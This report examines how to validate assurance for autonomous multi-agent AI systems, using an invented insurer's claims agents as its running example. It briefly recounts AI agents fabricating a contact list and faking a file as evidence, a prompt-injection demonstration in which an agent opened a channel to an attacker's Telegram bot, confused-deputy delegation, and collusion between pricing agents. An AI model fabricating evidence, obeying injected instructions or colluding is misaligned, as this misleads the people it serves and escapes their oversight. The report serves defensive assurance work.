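# Validating the assurance of fully autonomous multi-agent AI systems

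## What assurance means for systems of autonomous agents

AI assurance is the practice of giving people good reason to believe that an AI system is fit for a particular use. An organisation states what must hold before the system may run, gathers evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the statement. Managers, regulators and customers rely on the result. Engineers developed the approach in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, for equipment whose parts and limits they could specify in advance. Those of AI agents are harder to specify. Agents are beginning to work in groups, pass tasks to one another and act without anybody approving each step, and how well existing assurance methods work for such groups is an open question.

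### Agents, chains and assemblies

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at Australia's Gradient Institute for the national government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. An agent handling an insurance claim might look up a policy by the customer's name, find two policies, and search again by address, though nobody wrote that sequence of steps beforehand. Reid and colleagues caution that words such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe patterns in what an agent produces and do not imply humanlike understanding.

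Two layers of software surround the model. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back, and it can include checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. Two agents that share a model can therefore behave quite differently, so testing the model alone is not enough to test the agent.

Many companies that use agents run one agent, or a few in a fixed order, within one organisation, usually with a person at a known decision point. This report calls that a single-chain deployment. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an example that the insurer has run in Australia since July 2025. Seven agents handle small claims for food that spoiled in a power cut, and their work takes less than five minutes. A planner starts the work, a second agent monitors data security, and others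 confirm the customer's cover, check the weather records, look for fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarises everything for a claims professional, who makes the payment decision.

Reid and colleagues found similar hand-offs when they consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. In customer-facing systems with several agents, one agent typically routed the query to a specialist and passed on all the original context. Often only one agent was active at a time, so agents had few chances to misunderstand each other.

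A multi-agent system, broadly defined, is any set of two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another, whether through a message, a structured request to another program, or a file that both can edit. The Allianz system meets this definition, but how much the agents decide among themselves matters more for assurance. Agents with more freedom can choose which other agent to consult, hand over part of a task, or start new copies of themselves to do the work. Each running copy has its own context and behaves as a separate agent, so it needs its own permissions, which Reid and colleagues say should generally be a subset of those of the agent that started it.

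A multi-agent system includes the agents, their tools, memory and communication channels, and the rules that coordinate them. An engineer can diagram the whole system before it runs if the agents work in a single chain, but when agents recruit partners and create sub-agents, the engineer has to reconstruct part of the diagram from the logs afterwards.

### What "fully autonomous" leaves to people

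Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have graded it for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the habit back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, named after the role left to the user:

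| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

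An agent's level of autonomy is a design decision and does not follow from its ability. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while an agent with only a calculator can run unattended.

The scale works less well for groups of agents, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and that may be another agent. An agent that waits for a supervising agent's approval is therefore at level four, even though no person sees the action. An assembly made up entirely of such agents could run without any human decision. For assurance, it is more useful to ask whether a person approves individual actions, and this report calls an assembly fully autonomous if nobody does. People still choose the assembly's goals and set its permissions and spending limits. They can also watch it and stop it, and they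 remain answerable for what it does.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That interpretation is plausible for a programmer sitting at the screen, but it applies less well to a system that processes claims overnight, when there may be nobody to interrupt it.

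The presence of an approver proves little by itself. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users can slide into rubber-stamping, and some insurers have already removed the approver for simple cases. Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that it processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Software extracts the details from invoices, compares them with the policy, and refers a case to staff when it is uncertain. This shows that an insurer can be willing to settle claims without a human deciding each one, but the process is far from an autonomous group of agents because nothing in it negotiates or delegates.

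### An invented insurer

Reid and colleagues saw few organisations deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026, apart from users of coding tools that start worker agents in parallel. An invented case is therefore easier to reason about than any real one. Suppose that a motor insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and gives them to five agents:

- **Intake** reads the claim form, the photographs and the repair estimate, and opens a file.
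- **Coverage** checks whether the customer's policy covers the loss.
- **Fraud check** looks for signs of deception, such as a photograph that appeared in an earlier claim.
- **Settlement** decides how much the insurer owes.
- **Payment** transfers the money.

The agents can send questions back to one another, and the settlement agent can create temporary sub-agents, for instance to price spare parts. Staff write the rules, cap the payouts, watch a dashboard and can halt all payments, but they don't approve individual claims.

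A claims handler who spent five minutes on each file would need about 833 hours a month for the whole caseload, or roughly five full-time jobs. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that humans must remain accountable, but that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

Some months after the launch, repair shops start using their own agents to submit estimates, dispute deductions and bargain with the settlement agent. The insurer did not build these agents and cannot inspect them, so it no longer governs every agent that affects a payment. Similar developments are already under way. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists Rote, a company founded in 2026 that says its agents file and defend body shops' claims. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026)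 describes consumers sending agents to collect quotes and compare premiums, and insurers admitting those agents under certain conditions.

The invented insurer most wants to prevent payment without valid cover, meaning payment for a loss that no policy in force covered. This could happen without any agent breaking down. Suppose the coverage agent confirms that the policy covers a collision. A repair shop's agent then adds a worn gearbox to the estimate, and the settlement agent accepts the addition as part of the same claim. The payment agent finds a file marked as covered and pays. The policy excludes wear, but the coverage agent checked the claim before the repair shop's agent added the gearbox. If this happened in one claim out of a thousand, the insurer would make ten such payments a month, and each file would look complete.

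### Claims, evidence and argument

Before the system goes live, somebody has to decide whether it may. An assurance case is a structured way to support that decision. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into three elements. Claims state what must hold for the system to be acceptable. Evidence is what people have observed of the system that bears on those claims. The argument explains why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add a helpful strictness about the first element: a claim is a statement that is either true or false about a property of a particular object. "Our agents are trustworthy" would be hard to use. "Fewer than a stated share of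 payments go out without valid cover" will do. (The word is awkward in an insurance example, where customers also make claims; the context has to tell them apart.)

Suppose the insurer tests its five agents on several thousand past cases for which experienced staff have established the right answer, and wrongful payments stay below the limit. These results are the evidence. The argument is that they will also hold for next month's cases, because the old cases resemble the new ones, the agents and their tools are the same, and the other parties behave as they did before. When the repair shops' agents arrive, the claim is unchanged and the test results are still accurate. But none of the tested cases involved a counterpart that bargained, so the assumption about the other parties' behaviour no longer holds. Richard and colleagues regard this as the characteristic weakness of assurance for agents.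 An organisation can meet every procedural requirement for testing and still be unable to justify applying the results to the system it runs, because established methods rely on assumptions that agents undermine.

The same authors separate three activities that everyday speech runs together under "testing":

- *Testing* produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions.
- *Evaluation* applies judgement to the data against stated criteria.
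- The *determination to field*, their military term for the decision to deploy, weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation.

At the insurer, the test team might report three wrongful payments in 2,000 runs, and an evaluator then judges whether three is too many. Without changing the test results, the board may hold back a system that passed because a regulator is nervous, or launch one that narrowly failed because customers are waiting three weeks for their money. Keeping testing, evaluation and the launch decision separate also makes it possible to tell, if the launch goes badly, whether the data, the evaluator's judgement or the business decision was at fault.

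The assurance case descends from the safety case, an assurance case whose main claim concerns safety. British authorities first formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988 led to much wider use. The official inquiry under Lord Cullen concluded that complying with detailed regulations had not been enough to ensure safety, as *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) recounts. A safety case shifts the burden to operators, who have to show why their own installations are safe, regardless of what the regulations cover. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends the change by arguing that rule-makers could never have kept up with the technology, a reason that applies at least as well to AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind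 have both included safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on release, whereas older industries maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system.

### Is the system safe, and is the verdict reliable?

An assurance framework is a set procedure for producing and judging assurance cases or similar evidence. Anyone who relies on one faces two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a particular system is safe enough, and whether people who follow the framework approve systems that are safe enough and reject those that are not.

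The loss of a British military aircraft shows what happens when nobody examines the assurance framework. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been declared safe in a completed safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers for several hundred thousand pounds. Hardly anyone at the aircraft's home base knew that it existed. The manufacturers had left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one.

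A single wrong verdict does not show that a framework is bad, because even a good procedure sometimes errs. But Haddon-Cave found the same faults across military safety cases generally. They set out to argue that equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be, and auditors examined the process more than the substance. He quoted a former railway inspector, who had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that the question of whether the safety case itself was adequate was "seldom asked". Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them, slimmed down and renamed "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed and rejected that idea, so specialists who accept the criticism still disagree about the remedy.

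"Validation" can also be confusing because it has several meanings. Engineers usually validate a system by checking whether it serves its intended use. Here, validation means checking whether a test, a verdict or a whole framework for judging a system gives users the information its makers promise about the system in use. Lee and colleagues use the word in a third sense. They propose a "validator" with which government bodies or accredited third parties would check submitted safety cases for completeness, consistency and compliance. This check would catch a missing test report, but it could not establish how often complete and compliant cases lead to the wrong verdict.

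Suppose an assessor approves the invented insurer's system, and a careful review of the first three months finds no payment without valid cover. This is encouraging about the system but very weak evidence that the assessor's framework works, because an assessor who approved every system without looking would also have been right about this one. To learn whether the framework works, somebody has to apply it to systems that ought to fail the assessment and see whether they do.

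## Why evidence from single-chain deployments may not carry over

An organisation that wants to assure a group of agents can draw on published guidance and decades of testing practice. What the guidance covers and what the tests assume determine how far evidence from a single-chain deployment applies to agents that choose their own partners.

### Current frameworks and groups of agents

In May 2026, IMDA released version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, which added a section on multi-agent risks. One of these risks is miscoordination, where agents interpret the user's intent differently and work towards different goals. Another is conflict, as when a customer support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks them. IMDA also warns of collusion between different companies' pricing agents, which could observe one another's prices and converge on higher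 ones without being instructed to. It adds that researchers are still studying how far such risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

IMDA tells organisations to test agents "individually and together", across the entire workflow and in an environment close to the real one. Testers should check, for example, what happens to the other agents when an attacker compromises one. The advice is sensible but general, since IMDA recommends repeated runs on varied data but leaves organisations to decide how many are enough. More detail may follow. IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agentic applications, according to the digital ministry's January 2026 announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

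The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guide covers whole systems as well as single agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agentic systems as "composed of agents", and NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* mentions risks from components, integrations and downstream use. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies want organisations to start with lower-risk tasks and progress from there. They also advise organisations to assume that agentic systems "may behave unexpectedly" until evaluation methods and standards mature, as quoted in Autokaam's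 *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

Reid and colleagues list both documents as guidance for single agents, alongside the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks from a software security organisation. That label is too narrow. IMDA's document has a clear section on multi-agent systems, and Reid and colleagues cite the OWASP list for a rule about delegation, which is that an agent should check its authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff. NIST, the American standards agency, has planned separate "control overlays", sets of security controls fitted to a kind of system, for single-agent and multi-agent use. The people who write these frameworks evidently know that groups of agents are different, but it is harder to get from test results to a justified claim about the group.

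### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues approached that problem by looking for the assumptions testers normally make. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO military bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They kept only the assumptions that a method's description stated or directly implied, which left eight. The table applies these to the invented insurer.

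| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How the insurer's agents strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Behaviour falls into classes, and one example can stand for its class | Two payouts of the same size look alike, but one followed an undisputed estimate and the other a round of bargaining |
| Specifiable inputs | Testers can say beforehand what the system will receive | The fraud agent decides which records and photographs to search |
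| Fixed connections | Testers know all the tools and services before launch | Repair shops' agents join months later |
| Repeatability | Repeated runs are independent draws from one stable process | The same claim can take a different path each time, and notes from one run can influence the next |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agents build up notes on past disputes while the version number stays the same |
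| Stable objective | The goal during the test is still the goal in use | During a backlog, the settlement agent may start to favour speed over accuracy |
| Composability | Tested parts and specified connections explain the whole | The agents write their messages to one another as they go |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | Nobody reviews individual claims |

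Most of these assumptions, including bounded behaviour, are already doubtful for a single agent. A tester of ordinary claims software might try one claim below the customer's excess and one above it, and let each stand for thousands like it, because the software treats all claims in a class alike. An agent's behaviour is a whole sequence of searches, messages and tool calls, and a bad sequence can still end in a correct payout. If the settlement agent pays without waiting for the coverage check, and the loss happens to be covered, the agent would pass a test that checks only the final answer.

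Agents that choose their own inputs also make experiments harder to interpret. If testers alter a photograph to see whether the fraud agent notices, the agent may respond by searching different records, so a changed verdict could come from the photograph or from the records. Evidence can also go out of date as the agents' memories change. The insurer could prevent this by freezing the agents' memory, but they would then lose the benefit of remembering.

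A single chain avoids some of these problems because it has a fixed order of work and a human decision point. Tests of such a chain can come fairly close to the conditions of use, so their results deserve some weight. Problems arise when an organisation relaxes the fixed order or the human decision point but still relies on those results.

Richard and colleagues inferred the strain on each assumption from the properties of agents rather than measuring it in experiments. They also relied on public documents, so classified programmes and informal practice may be ahead of what they found. Their list is a good guide to where an assurance argument might fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

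### Why the whole may not follow from the parts

Composability matters most for groups because it would let an organisation test its agents separately and combine the results. Richard and colleagues say that this inference holds only if each agent behaves in the group much as it did in its own test, and if the connections between agents are specified well enough for engineers to reason about their combined behaviour.

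In conventional software, a specification defines what one program can send to another. The insurer's old coverage program might have sent the payment program a claim number and a yes or no, and a tester could try every kind of message before launch. A coverage agent might instead write, "Collision confirmed, policy in force, no concerns." The settlement agent then has to decide whether "no concerns" applies to the collision or to everything on the estimate. No tester could have listed all such sentences beforehand, because the coverage agent composes them while it works. The settlement agent's own test also used inputs that a tester supplied, which may not resemble what the coverage agent writes.

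Designers can fix part of this. IMDA and Reid and colleagues both recommend that agents exchange structured messages with fixed fields instead of free text. Reid and colleagues quote GitHub's engineers, who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability". At the insurer, the coverage agent could send a list of the exact items it had checked, and the payment agent could refuse to pay for a gearbox that was not on the list. But designers have to foresee that this field will be needed, and a correctly formatted message can still contain false information. Bargaining is also hard to reduce to fixed fields, so the insurer would have to give up some of the flexibility it wanted from agents.

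Richard and colleagues describe four ways a group of agents can fail even though its members passed their tests. The gearbox payment is an example of joint inconsistency, where outputs that are valid separately contradict each other. The coverage agent was right about the collision, and the settlement agent priced the full estimate correctly. The mistake appears only when somebody compares what the first agent checked with what the second agent priced, and a test of either agent alone does not make that comparison.

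An error can also pass from one agent to the next. Suppose an accident happened on 8 March, after the policy lapsed on 5 March, but the intake agent misreads the date as 3 March. The coverage agent then finds that the policy was in force, and the payment agent receives the claim as a confirmed entitlement. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

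Something similar happened outside the laboratory in the AI Village, a public project in which agents running on several companies' models share a workspace. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies was not enough to stop the error.

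Emergent behaviour is harder to trace because it belongs to no single agent. For example, the coverage agent might return a doubtful item to the settlement agent with a question, and the settlement agent might send it back with a comment. The file then records two reviews. Tested alone, each agent would have kept questioning the item, but together each treats the other's review as a reason for confidence, and the item goes through although neither agent approved it.

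The last of the four is configuration. The way engineers connect the agents can affect the outcome as much as the agents themselves. If the coverage check comes before bargaining, the gearbox gets through, but if it comes just before payment, the coverage agent sees the gearbox and can reject it. The models, instructions and individual test scores could be identical in both cases.

Testing the group as a whole is necessary, but the work grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents can form 26 different combinations of two or more, six can form 57, and ten can form 1,013. Whole-group tests can also be too noisy to be conclusive. Richard and colleagues cite a review by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

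### A proof that safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the problem a mathematical form. He describes a system by its capabilities, which are things it can do, and by rules that state which capabilities together produce another. Three capabilities from the insurer are enough to follow the argument:

- *a*: adding an item to a claim after the coverage check
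- *b*: paying any claim marked as covered
- *f*: paying for a loss that no policy covered

There is one rule: *a* and *b* together produce *f*. Spera calls everything that can be reached from a set of capabilities its closure, written cl. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden, and here *f* is forbidden. The closures are:

- cl({*a*}) = {*a*}
- cl({*b*}) = {*b*}
- cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *f*}

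Agent A has only *a*. It can alter a file but can't pay anyone. Agent B has only *b*, and it pays for exactly what the coverage agent checked. Each is safe alone, but when they work on the same claims, they can reach *f* together. This single counterexample refutes the principle that joining safe sets always gives a safe set. The failure requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, A or B could reach alone anything the pair could reach.

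Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have long known that harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. He considers the proof's simplicity a strength because it means that better design of the individual agents can't remove the problem. His reasoning is fair within the limits of the model, but the theorem assumes that somebody has listed every capability, rule and forbidden outcome. In the model, an agent either has a capability or lacks it, and never loses one. A rule takes effect whenever its preconditions are present, and agents that work together pool all their capabilities.

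Under these assumptions, adding an agent can only enlarge what the group can reach. The model therefore cannot directly represent an agent whose job is to stop the others. If the insurer added a second coverage check before payment, an engineer would have to model it by deleting the rule that links *a* and *b* to *f*. A theory of how real groups fail should eventually account for the fact that adding a member can make them safer.

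The theorem also doesn't establish how often safe agents form unsafe groups. It shows only that some do, so a particular group may still be safe. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks contained a conjunctive dependency, meaning a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. These figures measure how often the dependency occurred, though readers could easily mistake them for failure rates.

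Such steps are mostly harmless. In Spera's example, a travel system sensibly books a flight only when it has both a price and a visa check. The 42.6% figure includes combinations of the kind the theorem requires whether or not they lead to anything forbidden, and Spera states that it does not show that any safety incident occurred. He also accepts that the program used to identify dependencies in ToolBench could have systematically counted too many or too few, although two people who checked a 10% sample largely agreed with each other. He had not yet completed a planned replication on two further benchmarks.

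If the same share applied to the insurer, about 4,260 of its 10,000 monthly claims would involve a combined step. The number of these paid without valid cover could be zero, ten or several hundred, depending on which combinations are harmful, which agents can bring them about, and how often they do. Reid and colleagues report that roughly one in three failures in an empirical study of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, but that is a share of failures rather than of all runs, so it doesn't settle the number either.

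Spera's model is more useful for design. An engineer can work out the smallest forbidden combinations once, though this may take a lot of computation for a large system, and then check every new group against the list. The insurer's list has one entry, the pair *a* and *b*, so whenever an agent recruits another, software can check whether the group now holds both.

### The case that existing governance is enough

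Auditors would recognise that check, because companies have long prevented the employee who approves an invoice from also paying it. Companies have also managed without composability. Insurers, for example, never had a specification of what their employees would write to one another, and staff have always misread messages, passed on errors and occasionally colluded. Insurers could still pay claims because they limited what each person could do and reviewed the records afterwards. On this view, a company can apply the same controls to its agents without waiting for a new science of assurance.

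Reid and colleagues accept a good part of this argument. They think that organisations should extend their existing governance to agents instead of reinventing it, and they name four controls that carry over:

- *least privilege*, which gives each role only the permissions that its work requires
- *separation of duties*, which stops one actor from both starting and approving a consequential action
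- *audit trails*
- *checks on suppliers and other counterparties*

Some controls may work better on software than on people. An employee can ignore a spending limit in a manual, but an agent can't exceed a limit that the payment system enforces. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those limits, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

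The consultancy PwC proposes in *Validating multi-agent AI systems* that companies test agents as modules and reuse the results, provided they check each time whether the assumptions still hold in the new setting. The assembled system would get its own identifier and version number, so that nobody mistakes approval of the agents for approval of the group. This is a reasonable compromise, although checking the assumptions may take most of the effort.

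### What needs extending and what breaks

Reid and colleagues look at four practices that are strained when agents interact: authorisation, attribution, oversight and evaluation. Authorisation, which ensures that each agent acts within a mandate from a person or organisation, needs extending because agents delegate. The insurer may have denied its fraud agent the power to pay, but the fraud agent can still ask the payment agent to pay. If the payment agent takes the request for a legitimate instruction, the separation of duties fails even though every permission is set correctly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Language models are especially prone to it because their developers generally haven't trained them to question the authority behind an instruction.

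The remedy is to check authority repeatedly, as the OWASP list calls for, and to give sub-agents narrow permissions. For example, a sub-agent that prices spare parts should be able to read price lists but not customers' bank details. It should also stop when the agent that started it stops, or it may carry on with nobody in charge.

Attribution means working out which agent caused an outcome and who is responsible for that agent. Ordinary audit trails help, but they have to identify each running copy, since five copies of the settlement agent could otherwise appear as one. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why attribution fails: the record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or there may have been no decisive step because the harm arose from many reasonable actions. Better record-keeping can help in the first two cases but not the third.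 The gearbox payment comes close to the third case, which is a good reason to name the person answerable for wrongful payments before any occur.

Oversight fails more seriously, because it relies on people keeping pace with the agents. If claims arrive at a steady rate, day and night, the insurer's agents will process about 860 of them between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. A fault that began on Friday could affect all of them before anyone looked. Adding approvers would not necessarily help. Richard and colleagues observe that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes routine, so a 99% approval rate could reflect either. A fully autonomous system needs automatic limits that act as fast as the agents do, with people setting the limits and investigating when one is reached.

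Identical copies also weaken the safeguard of having a second worker check the first. A second employee is a useful checker partly because her habits and experience differ from the first's. If the insurer runs its settlement agent and its checker on the same model with similar instructions, whatever misleads one may well mislead the other. A flaw in an agent's specification also appears in every copy at once, rather than staying with one worker as an employee's flaw does.

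Short-lived identities remove deterrence. The risk of losing her job can deter a claims handler from approving false claims, but it can't deter a sub-agent that exists for a minute. Responsibility therefore has to rest with the people and companies that deploy the sub-agent. Outsiders deploy the repair shops' agents, and the insurer can check these suppliers only as far as its contracts and access allow. IMDA warns that testing becomes more difficult when agents cross organisational boundaries, particularly if one organisation can't inspect the other's system. For example, a shop might change its agent's model overnight without the insurer knowing.

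The comparison with human organisations helps least with evaluating whether a system is fit for its purpose. An insurer knows that its claims department works well because it has watched the department pay claims for years, not because each employee passed an exam. A new group of agents has no such history. The success of human organisations is therefore a good reason to use limits, records and separate duties, but it doesn't support judging a group by testing its members. A cap on payouts would reduce the loss from each wrongful payment, but it would not show that the share of wrongful payments stays below the level the insurer has claimed.

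The insurer can still use some of its earlier evidence. If it tested the intake agent on accident forms, the results remain useful while the forms and the agent stay the same. A test of the payment cap also carries over, because the cap is enforced outside the agents. The coverage agent's good score is weaker evidence because it applies only to the items the agent sees. To rely on that score, the insurer would first have to show that nothing can enter a claim after the agent has reviewed it.

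## Drawing the system boundary and choosing the claims to test

The people, programs and files that can reach a claim determine whether anything can enter it after the coverage agent has reviewed it. An assessor therefore starts by recording what belongs to the system, what it may encounter and what it must never do. Test results apply to the recorded system, and someone has to decide separately whether they apply to any other.

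Drawing this boundary is difficult even for a company that owns every agent. Reid and colleagues list it as an open problem because agents and the links between them can change while the system runs, and the agents' actions change their environment. They report that many agentic systems never leave the experimental phase because risk assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't characterise.

### What to fix before testing

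For the invented insurer, the record would cover eight things:

- *Agents and models*: the five agents, their instructions, and the exact version of the model behind each
- *Tools*: every program and database that an agent can call, and what the agent can change there
- *Memory*: what it contains when a test starts, and which agents can add to it
- *Channels*: messages, shared files, and any other place where one agent can leave something that another will read
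- *Sub-agents*: which agents may create them, how many, with what permissions and for how long
- *Outside parties*: who can send information in, by what route, and whether a person or an agent sends it
- *Operating conditions*: the kinds, sizes and numbers of claims that the system may handle
- *Forbidden outcomes*: payment without valid cover, refusal of a valid claim, and disclosure of a customer's bank details

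The insurer can fix some of these entries exactly, such as the model version, if its supplier agrees not to change the model without notice. It can't list the sub-agents in advance, but it can limit them to three per claim and shut each one down after ten minutes. It can often only state an assumption about outside parties, such as that repair shop employees write the estimates, and keep checking whether it still holds.

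Channels are easy to overlook. The empty file that misled the agents in the AI Village was a channel, even though no agent had sent it to anyone. New channels can also appear while a system is running. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs hid instructions in material that an agent would read. The agent then set up a new chat connection and began answering messages from the attacker's bot on Telegram. A repair shop's agent might similarly invite the settlement agent to continue bargaining on another platform. To prevent this, the insurer can let its agents connect only to services on an approved list, and have them treat any web address from a counterparty as text, never as an instruction. Without that enforcement, the insurer's record of the system may omit channels that its agents are using.

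Richard and colleagues take their approach to operating conditions from automated driving. A carmaker can't test every possible journey, so it declares an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car should work. Testers then sample from those conditions and report how much of the domain they covered. The insurer could declare that its agents handle collision damage to private cars, repairs of up to $5,000, and no more than 500 claims a day. Staff would handle a $7,000 repair, as well as any claims over the daily limit on the day after a hailstorm.

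Richard and colleagues doubt that the idea transfers easily to military command, where conditions are harder to state in advance and an adversary is trying to disrupt them. Motor insurance is an intermediate case. Hailstorms happen regardless of the payment rules, but a dishonest repair shop might study the rules to exploit them.

### Three tiers of governance

The entry for outside parties determines much of what an assessor can do next. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. A deployment still counts as singular if a supplier runs the underlying model, because the organisation and the supplier are then jointly deploying one agent.

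Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared framework. It combines an agreement about obligations, disputes and liability with common infrastructure, such as message formats and a register of identities. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because both follow international rules. The participants may write the framework together, or a single mediator may set it, as an online marketplace does for its sellers.

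In an open environment, no common framework binds the agents. Some organisations may adopt the same voluntary standards, but nobody can require the others to.

| | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the logs? | The organisation sees all of them | Each participant sees its own, and a shared audit system can join them if the framework provides one | Each organisation sees its own and whatever others volunteer |
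| Who can run a joint test? | The organisation | The participants together, if the agreement requires it and somebody provides a place to do it | Nobody can compel the others to take part |
| Who can stop the system? | The organisation | Each participant can stop its own agents, and a platform operator may be able to suspend the others | Each organisation can stop only its own agents |
| Who is responsible for harm? | The organisation | The participants, as the agreement divides liability | Each organisation for its own agents, and possibly nobody identifiable for the rest |

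The federated column lists several conditions, and an assessor should check each of them. A participant's cryptographic signature on its part of the log commits it to that account of events, but doesn't prove that the events happened. Shared message formats can also conceal disagreements. A repair shop might mark an estimate "authorised" because the customer has approved the work, while the insurer's agent takes it to mean that the insurer has agreed to pay. The framework has to define such terms as well as the fields that contain them. Reid and colleagues add that participants may be unable to use common infrastructure if their suppliers have adopted incompatible standards.

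In open environments, the main obstacle is establishing who is behind an agent. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could find only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents. Websites once had a similar problem proving their identity. Let's Encrypt, a free service, largely solved it by automatically issuing certificates to any site that could show it controlled its address. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent issuer for agents, and no organisation with both the standing and the funding to become one. The insurer's log might therefore record an agent's name accurately without allowing anyone to trace it to a person or company.

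### How the insurer changes tier

At launch, the system is under singular governance because the insurer governs all five agents and people at the repair shops send in estimates. When the shops start using agents, the system includes agents that the insurer doesn't govern, even though the insurer's own software hasn't changed.

The new tier depends on the shop. Suppose 80 shops belong to the insurer's approved network under a contract that requires them to identify their agents, keep logs and take part in tests. Their dealings with the settlement agent come under federated governance. If a shop without a contract sends an estimate through the public website, its agent belongs to the open tier. The settlement agent may bargain with both kinds of shop in the same minute, so the assessor should classify each connection rather than the system as a whole.

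Richard and colleagues describe the same effect in a military coalition. When another nation's system joins, the certified inventory and the record of which authority is responsible for what are immediately out of date. A coalition would at least know that a new member had joined, but the insurer might not. Reid and colleagues warn that companies can wrongly place a system in the singular tier because they built it for human customers or suppliers. Even if agents had a separate entrance, an undeclared agent could use the one meant for people, and capable agents increasingly pass the puzzles that websites use to exclude them. The insurer would be prudent to assume from the first day that agents write some of its estimates.

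### Four claims about the group

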